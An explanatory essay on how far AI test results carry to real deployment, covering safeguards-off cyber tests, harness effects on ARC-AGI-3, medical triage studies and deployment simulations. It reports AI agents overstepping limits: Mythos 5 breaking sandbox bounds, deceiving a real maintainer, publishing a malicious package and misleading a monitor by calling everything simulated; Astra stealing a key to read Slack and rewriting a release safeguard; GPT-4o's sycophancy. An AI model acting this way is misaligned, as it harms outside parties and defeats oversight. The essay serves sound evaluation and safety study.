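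In both cases a developer was testing its own filters on incidents it already knew about, so the results don't show that the filters would catch the next one. Still, Anthropic's margin was large. The incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of work per run, which would have given the filters many chances to stop the model.

The reply is less convincing about the tendencies behind the incidents. Anthropic believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out an attack. But it gave its models simulated jobs in software engineering, data engineering and system maintenance that they could not finish without testing or breaking the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment they worked in. Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits in 59 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15 per cent, and the newer Mythos 5.1 in none. A filter that looks for hacking would have fewer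 signs to detect in a task that starts as routine engineering.

Claude Code has a separate safeguard for this, an optional "auto mode" that checks actions before the agent takes them. Anthropic estimates that auto mode would have stopped two of its three main incidents. In the third, it would have blocked only 7 per cent of the model's actions.

Milder forms of the behaviour also turn up in everyday work. In OpenAI's simulation of its own staff's Codex tasks, the monitor raised serious flags on 34 of Astra's 54,218 attempts, or 0.063 per cent. In one, the user asked about duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, Astra rewrote a safeguard that was blocking the release of unreviewed code. These cases are rare and much less serious than an attack on a stranger's software project, but they arose from routine requests,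 with the standard Codex instructions and tools. In each, Astra went past a limit to finish its task, as the agents in AISI's test did.

### The Hugging Face breach

Developers sometimes run models internally with fewer filters. The Hugging Face breach began in an internal OpenAI evaluation, and METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The victim was a real company, even though no customer had access to that set-up.

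If OpenAI is right that its production safeguards would have prevented the breach, that is reassuring for its customers, but much less so for anyone whose systems the agents might reach during a test without those safeguards. A safeguards-off result is direct evidence about how the agents behave in such a test, because the safeguards are off there too.

OpenAI acknowledges this in its later documents. Its analysis of Astra's risks covers harmful actions that the model takes without a malicious user, and applies to both internal development and public release. After the breach, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its controls. It now monitors all internal work in which Astra uses tools, and it required Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. If the monitoring works, a test result obtained with the safeguards off is therefore weaker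 evidence about OpenAI's internal use today than it would have been in July.

Monitoring can fail, however. Anthropic tried one of its internal monitors on its own most serious incident, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

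Outside evaluations carry the same risk as internal ones. AISI allowed internet access on purpose, while Anthropic's testing partner and Irregular allowed it by mistake, and in all three cases agents acted against real targets. AISI noticed three days after the activity began, and only because its general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test machine. It has since tightened its controls, and it ran the tests it published in December without internet access.

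### One model, two levels of safeguards

Some customers also get a model with fewer filters. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Mythos 5 has the same weights as the public Fable 5, but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that it lacks Fable 5's safety classifiers.

AISI's incident therefore has different implications for the two groups of customers. Fable 5 users have a filter that was missing from the test and that, by Anthropic's account, would probably have ended a similar session early. Glasswing members have no such filter, and a security team could easily reproduce the three remaining differences between the test and ordinary use. If it asked Mythos 5 to attack a well-defended test network, gave it open internet access and forgot to set limits, it would come quite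 close to AISI's set-up.

AISI says the configurations it tested are not commercially available. That may be narrowly correct for Mythos 5, since nobody can simply buy access to it, but a reader could wrongly conclude that no customer uses the model without those classifiers.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement under a single model name. It planned to give Astra's advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers and then to approved defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is for the model with Daybreak Blue access. OpenAI helpfully says this beside the result, since ordinary ChatGPT subscribers should not expect the same performance.

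Checking who the users are reduces the risk of deliberate misuse, but it doesn't stop a model from taking unauthorised actions while working for an honest customer. It can also fail if somebody steals an approved customer's account, which OpenAI lists as a threat. But OpenAI runs its monitor for unauthorised actions on all outside use of Astra with tools, so a customer with fewer filters against misuse should still have that protection.

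AISI notes that developers of open-weight models permanently lose control over the safeguards. In a separate comparison, AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, a safeguards-off test of a closed model also gives a rough idea of what anyone will be able to run without filters within a year. This applies only to capability, because another company's model will have been trained differently and may be more or less inclined to overstep.

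### Possibility, ceiling and rate

AISI's incident shows that the behaviour is possible, although the faulty prompts and open internet access help to explain why it happened. Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real software maintainer without anyone telling it to.

A safeguards-off test can also give an approximate upper limit on what users of the filtered product could achieve. Filters generally take abilities away, so the product should do no better than the bare model with the same tools. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) says it disables safeguards in its tests with AISI to measure the most a model can do. But the result is an upper limit only if the testers tried at least as hard as a determined user would, which is difficult to know.

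AISI's latest results, reported in December 2026, show the difficulty. They come from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in, which AISI had expected to defeat every model released that year. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while Sol never did. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI regards these results as a minimum and thinks the models can probably do more. Better tools, a larger budget or a human expert might improve the results.

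Other features of the test made it easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several, including the lack of a security team to respond and a Windows protection that AISI had to turn off for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The results could therefore overstate how well the models would do against a company with an alert security team, and understate what they could do for an attacker with expert help.

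Evaluators have to infer a ceiling on what a model can do from its failures, and those depend heavily on who did the testing. When Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. When OpenAI's own specialists tested it, Astra produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The two teams may have meant different things by "hardened", but anyone who relied on Irregular's result alone could have set the ceiling too low.

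As with Heron's phishing emails, no test with the safeguards off can show how often harmful behaviour occurs in public use. Anthropic recreated its own incidents and AISI's in a simulated hacking task that had no permitted solution. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent, Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. Anthropic warns that another model was trying to provoke this behaviour. The company also says it doesn't know how often real users set impossible tasks or leave permission unclear.

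The rate of attacks in real use can depend heavily on the missing number. Suppose that Heron attacks an outsider in 30 per cent of such tasks, and that its filter misses one attack in 20. If one public session in a million involves a task like this, about 15 attacks per billion sessions will get past the filter. If one in a thousand does, about 15 per million will. Heron's test result would be the same in both cases.

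Searching past records can supply some of the missing information, but only if the records come from the right setting. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, then found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts turned up no others as serious. A rate of four in 481 million may understate how often such incidents would happen in real use, because the records came largely from Anthropic's own testing and training, and only 9.2 million of them showed possible signs of internet access. In most of the others, the model probably couldn't have reached an outsider even if it had been inclined to.

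## Do results from one product hold in other settings?

Even a complete record of how often Heron, the fictional model, fails in its chat app would not show how often it fails elsewhere. The same weights may run inside another company's application, a coding agent or a hospital tool. If Heron's maker publishes the weights, they may run on anyone's computer. A result from the chat app holds in another setting only if the differences between the two settings don't affect it.

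### What differs between settings

| Setting | System prompt | Tools | Users | Possible cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | The developer's | Web search, uploaded files | The general public | A bad answer, which the user may notice |
| API application | The customer's, or none | Whatever the customer attaches | The customer's own customers | Depends on the application |
| Coding agent | Detailed technical instructions | Files, command line, network | Mostly programmers | Lost data or a leaked password |
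| Hospital tool | The hospital's or its supplier's | Patient records | Clinicians or patients | Delayed or wrong treatment |
| Self-hosted copy | Chosen by whoever runs it | Chosen by whoever runs it | Unknown to the developer | Unknown to the developer |

Changing only the system prompt can change a result. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* gave models written medical cases and asked whether the person needed emergency care, a less urgent appointment, or no professional care. With a plain prompt, the models recognised only 13.4 per cent of the cases that needed no professional care. Two prompts modelled on human reasoning raised this to 24.6 and 29.8 per cent. Accuracy on emergencies fell from 100 per cent to 99 and 98 per cent, but the test included only two emergency cases, so this is weak evidence that the prompts made the models worse at recognising emergencies.

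Giving a model tools can make its results better or worse. Web search eliminates many factual errors, as OpenAI pointed out when it tested Claude without browsing in 2025. But tools also let a model act on its mistakes. If Heron's chat app advises a user to delete the wrong folder, the user can ignore the advice, but a coding agent may delete the folder before anyone reads its plan.

Users give models different amounts of information. A hospital tool might receive a form with symptoms, history and examination results, while a member of the public might write only that their back hurts. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* tested both kinds of input on cases of low back pain. ChatGPT 5.1 reasoned better when it had structured clinical information, but DeepSeek V3.2 made more accurate preliminary diagnoses from the main complaint alone. A hospital and a public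 health website could therefore reasonably choose different models from these results.

The stakes affect which errors matter and how many are acceptable, even though they don't change how often a model is wrong. In the study of care-seeking advice, 88 per cent of the models' errors recommended more urgent care than necessary. An emergency helpline might accept many unnecessary visits to avoid missing one heart attack. The same model would be nearly useless to a service meant to relieve crowded surgeries, because it sends almost everyone to a doctor.

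### How the mix of uses changes the overall rate

A developer may want one failure rate for everything people do with a model. It has to weight the rate in each context by that context's share of use:

overall rate = sum over all contexts of (share of use × failure rate in that context)

Suppose Heron fails in 0.1 per cent of chat sessions and 2 per cent of agent sessions. If 90 per cent of sessions are chat and 10 per cent are agent sessions, the overall failure rate is 0.29 per cent. If people come to use chat and agents equally, the overall rate rises to 1.05 per cent, more than three times as high, even though the model has not changed.

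The overall rate can rise even when the model improves in every setting. Suppose an update halves both of Heron's rates, to 0.05 per cent for chat and 1 per cent for agents. Customers like the better agent, so its share of use grows from 10 to 40 per cent. The overall rate then rises from 0.29 to 0.43 per cent. A journalist who saw only the two overall rates would conclude that the update had made Heron worse.

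The shares and the rates must use the same unit. If 2 per cent is a rate per session, the agents' share must be their share of sessions, even if agents account for most of the computing power or most of the text. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* makes a similar point about self-driving cars. A company that drives more miles has more opportunities to crash, so a count of crashes is a poor guide to risk unless it is divided by the right measure of exposure.

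The overall rate is not useful to most customers. A firm that runs Heron only as an agent should expect failures in about 2 per cent of sessions, seven times the 0.29 per cent in the developer's summary. The 2 per cent is also an average over many kinds of agent work, and the firm's own work may be easier or harder than most.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Changing the scaffold can greatly change a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported two scores for the model on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one scaffold and 99.9 per cent with the other.

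The Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
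|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores are each harness's best, and they come from different effort levels. When both harnesses use the same level, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high. Raising effort from low to maximum adds 45 points with the Standard harness but less than one with the Provider Adapter. Someone who tested Astra with only one harness would therefore be wrong about whether a customer using the other should pay for more reasoning.

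OpenAI had complained about the benchmark's harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out each game from scratch at every move, much as OpenAI's reasoning models had in Anthropic's tests a year earlier. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

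OpenAI recommends that testers use these settings because they match ChatGPT and Codex. ARC Prize defends its plain harness as a fair way to compare models from different companies, and believes a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. The result with OpenAI's settings is more relevant to a ChatGPT user, while someone comparing OpenAI with Google needs a harness that favours neither. A business that builds its own application may get a result close to either one. OpenAI still offers an older API alongside the one it recommends, and a customer who doesn't retain the model's reasoning could recreate much of the problem that held Sol back.

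*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, opens with the claim that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" and doesn't name the harness there. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including the outlet's own launch coverage, then compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that harness. Astra was still an enormous improvement, but part of the apparent gain came from the change of harness.

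Neither score predicts performance in office work. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

### Models alone and models with users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference the user can make. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten written medical scenarios. Participants said what kind of care they would seek, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted health website.

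| Task | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Name at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Choose the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as the control group did, but the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

The transcripts indicate why participants did not get the full benefit of the models' knowledge. The models nearly always named a relevant condition when researchers pasted in the whole scenario, but did so in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations with participants, partly because people left out details. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only some of the necessary information. Participants then had to pick from the model's suggestions, of which only about a third were correct, and many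 did not pick the right one. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar terms, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Doctors deal with the first of these problems by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between what patients first say and what a test supplies the "preformulation gap". It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's history were right for 66. A model tested on a tidy case description can skip much of the work of taking a history.

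Bean and colleagues found that neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how well real people did when using the models. Models sometimes scored above 80 per cent on exam questions about conditions for which people using them scored below 20. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model told to act as a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than real people, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people. Their results also varied too little. When choosing the level of care, they were either always right or always wrong in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario. These findings are a reason for caution about any evaluation in which a model plays the user, including Anthropic's long test conversations.

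The study's participants were not ill, so they felt none of the urgency or fear that might change how a patient types. The researchers reached the models through APIs and their own chat window, so they didn't test the ChatGPT app. They collected the data between August and October 2024, and the models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them will also do better.

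Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the latest models and human participants. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested a chatbot with patients in the Google Health App, but it compared three system prompts for preparing for an appointment. So the size of the gap for current models is unknown. A newer model might close much of it by asking better questions, but a higher exam score would not be evidence that it had.

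### How the answer format changes a medical result

Studies that tested newer models without human users show that the format of the test also affects the results. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reported that OpenAI's health product underestimated the urgency of 52 per cent of emergencies, for example by telling people with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two. In the test, the product had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that the 52 per cent comes from only four cases, each in 16 variations.

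They tested five models on their own asthma case, running each model 25 times with a required letter choice and 25 times with a free-text answer. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of the letter-choice runs and all of the free-text runs. Two Claude models correctly recommended it every time in both formats.

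A second experiment gave evidence against the idea that the original test was unfair and that natural conversation fixes the problem. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 60 original cases on six models. On the four emergencies, the models under-rated the urgency in 17 per cent of responses with the original format and 50 per cent with free text. All the free-text responses that under-rated the urgency advised care the same day, which the scoring counted as too slow. Many also told the patient to check something first and go to hospital if the result was bad. A one-message test can't score that kind of advice, although a chatbot can follow it up.

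Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because it wasn't available in their region, so their results don't prove that the product is safe. The results show that a triage error rate can depend heavily on the answer format. A hospital that wants short categories from a model therefore shouldn't rely on an error rate measured in free conversation, or vice versa.

Real conversations avoid this problem, but the mix of cases in them can change. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined 15,555 health conversations from four countries, including India and Nigeria. In all four, the high-risk rate rose with each generation of model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. This is surprising because the newer models do much better in exams. People may have brought more serious questions to the newer models, which would change the mix of cases as a shift from chat to agents does.

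### Networks without defenders

Results of hacking tests depend on the environment as well as the model. One of AISI's cyber ranges, The Last Ones, is a company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, by AISI's estimate. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The model failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. AISI says this doesn't show that the model is weak at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck earlier, in the ordinary office part of the network.

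AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the results.

| Range | First checkpoint | Newer checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Not completed | 3 of 10 |

A rise from three to six successes in ten attempts could easily be luck, but the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower, a range that no model had finished before. A report based on the earlier checkpoint that said Mythos Preview can't complete Cooling Tower would have been wrong about the model within weeks.

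The ranges behind both sets of results had no active defenders and lacked defensive software that real companies often use. The tests also started with the attacker already inside the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

A defender could make a large difference even with a small chance of noticing each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a security team has a 5 per cent chance of spotting and stopping each of the 32 steps. An attacker that otherwise never failed would complete all of them only 19 per cent of the time. A model that succeeds in 60 per cent of undefended attempts would succeed in about 12 per cent of defended ones. This assumes that the model would behave the same way with someone watching. AISI's ranges did not penalise actions that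 would set off an alarm, so the results can't show how stealthy the model would be if it had to avoid detection.

The tests can also understate ability. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. AISI has since tested newer models on Zero Energy, the hardened network that GPT-6 Astra solved. That result gives some evidence of how Astra performs against a defended network, but it doesn't show how Mythos Preview would perform against one.

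### Downloaded models

Publishing a model's weights removes nearly all of the developer's control over the setting. Monitoring, filters and account bans work only while requests pass through the developer's service, and the developer can't later withdraw copies of the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that users can also often undo a model's refusal training. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

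A finding that depends on the developer's filters therefore doesn't apply to a self-hosted copy unless the person running it adds similar filters. A hospital that downloads Heron gets the 20 per cent compliance rate from the earlier example, not the 1 per cent that remained after filtering, and someone who trains away the refusals gets a rate closer to 100. When a developer plans to publish a model's weights, testing a helpful-only variant with safeguards off matters most for assessing misuse.

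Price is also part of the setting, because it limits how many times people can try. AISI estimates that one long attempt on its cyber ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. DeepSeek got less far on average, but a success rate per attempt understates what someone could achieve with that many tries.

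With self-hosting, nobody can change the model without the user's knowledge, which helps anyone who relies on test results. AISI lists this stability among the benefits of open-weight models. A hospital that tests its downloaded copy of Heron with its own prompt and tools can keep using the result until it changes that setup.

### The domain of use as part of the claim

Engineers call the conditions in which a self-driving car is supposed to operate its operational design domain. These include things such as the area, the type of road, the weather and the traffic. A company whose cars have a good record on dry city streets needs evidence from icy mountain roads before it can claim they are safe there.

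*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* argues that claims about other AI systems need the same discipline. It treats the domain as "part of the claim itself", though people often add it as a qualification after the result. On this view, "Heron gives safe medical advice" is incomplete, and a version that someone could check is "Heron gave safe advice in 98 per cent of cases that nurses entered on a standard form".

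The paper's driving examples show how results depend on test conditions. California used to publish how often human drivers had to take over from each company's test cars. People used these figures to compare companies, but each company had chosen its own vehicles, routes and conditions, so one that tested on harder roads could look worse. A study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with no human driver made a better comparison because it measured crashes per mile against a human benchmark. Its result still depends on where and when those cars drove.

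An operating domain for a language model will be vaguer than one for a car, because people's purposes are much harder to define than roads and weather. It will also be harder to enforce. A taxi company can stop its cars from leaving an approved area. The developer of a general-purpose model can write a usage policy, but a user can still ask the chat app about chest pain, whether or not the developer meant it as a medical tool. Since users will often step outside the domain, developers have good reason to test likely uses they don't intend. They should still state the tested domain in their claims.

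AISI already attaches such conditions to some results. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes. The estimate is for AISI's own set-up with 2.5 million tokens per task, and it applies only to tasks similar to those in AISI's test suite.

### Deciding what to test before testing

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes that an organisation describe the setting before it chooses any test. The organisation would interview the people who will use, oversee or be affected by the system, and study how they work now. It would then write a "context brief" that lists their priorities, the decisions at stake, the likely uses and the main uncertainties. The brief would also restate each vague worry as something observable, and record whether a test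 of the model's output could settle it or whether someone has to watch the system in use.

Their example is a publicly owned railway that wants an AI tool to rank job applicants. A benchmark might measure how well the ranking matches expert judgement. But a busy recruiter may read only the names at the top, so the tool could determine who gets an interview even if everyone agrees that humans make the decision. The railway would have to watch recruiters at work to find out whether this happens. It would also want to know whether the tool saves time or creates extra checking, and whether staff take the blame for its mistakes.

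*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes a related project called FRAME, which gives large panels of people realistic tasks with commercial systems. It is meant to measure what Schwartz and Waters call "user entropy", the variety in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and work around a tool. Most benchmarks are designed to remove this variety. Schwartz and Waters compare a benchmark to a clinical trial, which tests a drug under controlled conditions, and say that AI also needs something like epidemiology to find out what happens once people start using it.

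Both papers mainly propose methods that organisations would need to try to find out whether they lead to better decisions. The medical study gives some reason to expect they would. Exam scores would not have revealed the problem, but a health service could have discovered it before release by asking how patients describe their symptoms.

### Are there too many contexts to test?

Developers can fairly reply that a general-purpose model has too many uses to test them all, because every customer can write a different system prompt and attach different tools. Testing with people is slow, and detecting rare failures takes enormous samples. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* notes that it takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving to show a difference between cars in rare, severe outcomes. No company could collect that much evidence separately for every type of road, let alone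 every use of a chatbot. General benchmarks are also cheap to run, repeatable and comparable, unlike most local pilot studies.

This is a strong argument against demanding a test of every context, but it doesn't justify assuming that results from tested contexts hold in untested ones. The mixture formula shows how much the untested contexts could affect the overall failure rate. Suppose Heron's tests cover 95 per cent of its use and find a failure rate of 0.1 per cent. If the rate in the remaining 5 per cent could be anywhere from zero to 10 per cent, the overall rate lies between about 0.1 and 0.6 per cent. The developer can publish that range, and can narrow it by testing the largest or most worrying part of the remainder.

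The formula also helps a developer decide what to test first. The developer would do better to consider each context's share of use, its likely failure rate and the harm a failure could do than to test contexts strictly in order of popularity. In the earlier example, agents made up only 10 per cent of Heron's use but caused more than two-thirds of its failures, so testing by popularity would put most of the effort into chat. Records of earlier use can supply the shares, though a new product may attract new users.

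Developers can also vary one feature at a time instead of copying whole products. Fraile Navarro and colleagues kept the medical facts the same and changed only the wording or the answer format. A developer could run the same cases with several system prompts, with and without tools, and with brief and detailed user messages. This takes much less work than simulating hundreds of products, but it can miss effects that appear only when features are combined. An effect measured on one model also may not apply to another. Requiring a letter as the answer made the asthma result much worse for some models and made no difference for others.

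The developer and the customer can also divide the testing. The developer is best placed to test the model under a range of conditions, because it has the access and the money. The customer, such as a hospital or railway, knows its own users and can test the finished tool with them. This works only if the developer reports its test conditions in enough detail for the customer to see what was not tested.

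### What justifies carrying a result over?

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* proposes an "evaluation contract", a written statement of what has to match before anyone compares deployed systems. It covers the ability being evaluated, the outcome counted, the opportunities for failure, the domain, how the data was produced and the comparison system. The same list works well for deciding whether a result from one product applies to another. For each item that differs between the two products, a reader can ask whether the difference could plausibly change the result, and in which direction.

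In tests of ability, a success is better evidence of how a model will do in other settings than a failure is, and the same holds between versions of a model. Astra's 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness was good evidence that it would do at least as well with OpenAI's own features. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored low partly because the test did not retain its reasoning, and not only because its ability was limited, so a customer who did retain it could have got much better results.

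Applying an error rate or tendency measured in one product to another requires evidence that the setting makes little difference. If Heron's rate of bad medical advice stays between 1.0 and 1.3 per cent across five very different prompts, two interfaces and several groups of real users, it is reasonable to expect a similar rate in a new setting that resembles them. If the rate varies from 0 to 100 per cent depending on the answer format, as it did in the asthma case, the result applies only to the format tested.

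When the stakes are high, a customer can test the product in its own setting. Suppose a hospital tries Heron on 300 typical cases, with its own staff typing, and sees no serious errors. The hospital can then be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of serious errors is below 1 per cent, using the standard rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of cases. To support a claim of less than 0.1 per cent, it would need about 3,000 cases without a serious error. The hospital can use the developer's report to decide which errors to look for, but the report can't replace this test. The hospital should repeat the test whenever the model, the system prompt or the tools change.

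## How well have tests before release predicted behaviour after release?

A developer usually has to predict how a new model will behave for all of its users at once, whereas a hospital can try a tool with its own staff before relying on it. In a well-documented case in April 2025, OpenAI got this prediction wrong. It has since begun to forecast how often a new model will misbehave and to compare the forecast with what happens after release.

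### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model much more sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch checked mostly for harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. The only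 warning came from staff who chat with each new model before launch, some of whom said this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the good test results and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test is the most instructive of these failures because it used the real product and real users. It measured approval through thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and a flattering model can do well on all three. OpenAI had also just added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, so the test measured much the same quality that training had strengthened. A larger A/B test would probably have given the same reassuring result with greater statistical confidence.

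OpenAI had also tested each change in the update separately, and each looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that the changes together had made the model sycophantic.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with traits such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce small updates as well as large ones.

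Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that a model's results in tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the settings tested. One bad launch can't show how large the gap usually is, so measuring it requires comparing many predictions with their later outcomes.

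### How a deployment simulation works

The largest such comparison described here is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI. They replay real conversations using a model that the company has not yet released. The method has five steps.

1. They take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
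2. The new model writes the next answer, in an environment that imitates the product.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. They fix the instructions for a set of graders, which are language models that each look for one kind of misbehaviour. The share of answers that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

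Suppose the makers of Heron, the fictional model from earlier sections, want to release Heron 2. They replay 100,000 conversations, and a grader finds 12 answers in which Heron 2 claims to have finished work it hasn't done, so the forecast is 12 per 100,000. If the real rate after release is 18 per 100,000, the forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Williams and colleagues measure most forecast errors this way, and a forecast of 18 followed by a rate of 12 would be an error of the same size.

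The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The graders looked for 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine involve dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search.

Two simpler methods served as a comparison. One used OpenAI's hard-prompt tests, which consist of real conversations that earlier models handled badly. The other assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

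### What the forecasts got right and wrong

A developer deciding whether to release a model will want to know at least whether a problem is likely to get better or worse. Williams and colleagues had 13 cases in which the real rate of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them, and the hard-prompt tests in seven.

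Three of the hard-prompt tests' six misses concerned extremism. Every model had a failure rate of zero on that test, so it predicted no change each time, which counted as a miss. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the hard prompts seven, a much smaller lead. It is still fair to count the extremism misses, because a test on which every model gets a perfect score is of little use for forecasting.

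Nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot. Including the cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts were right in 16. Random guessing would be right in about 13 or 14.

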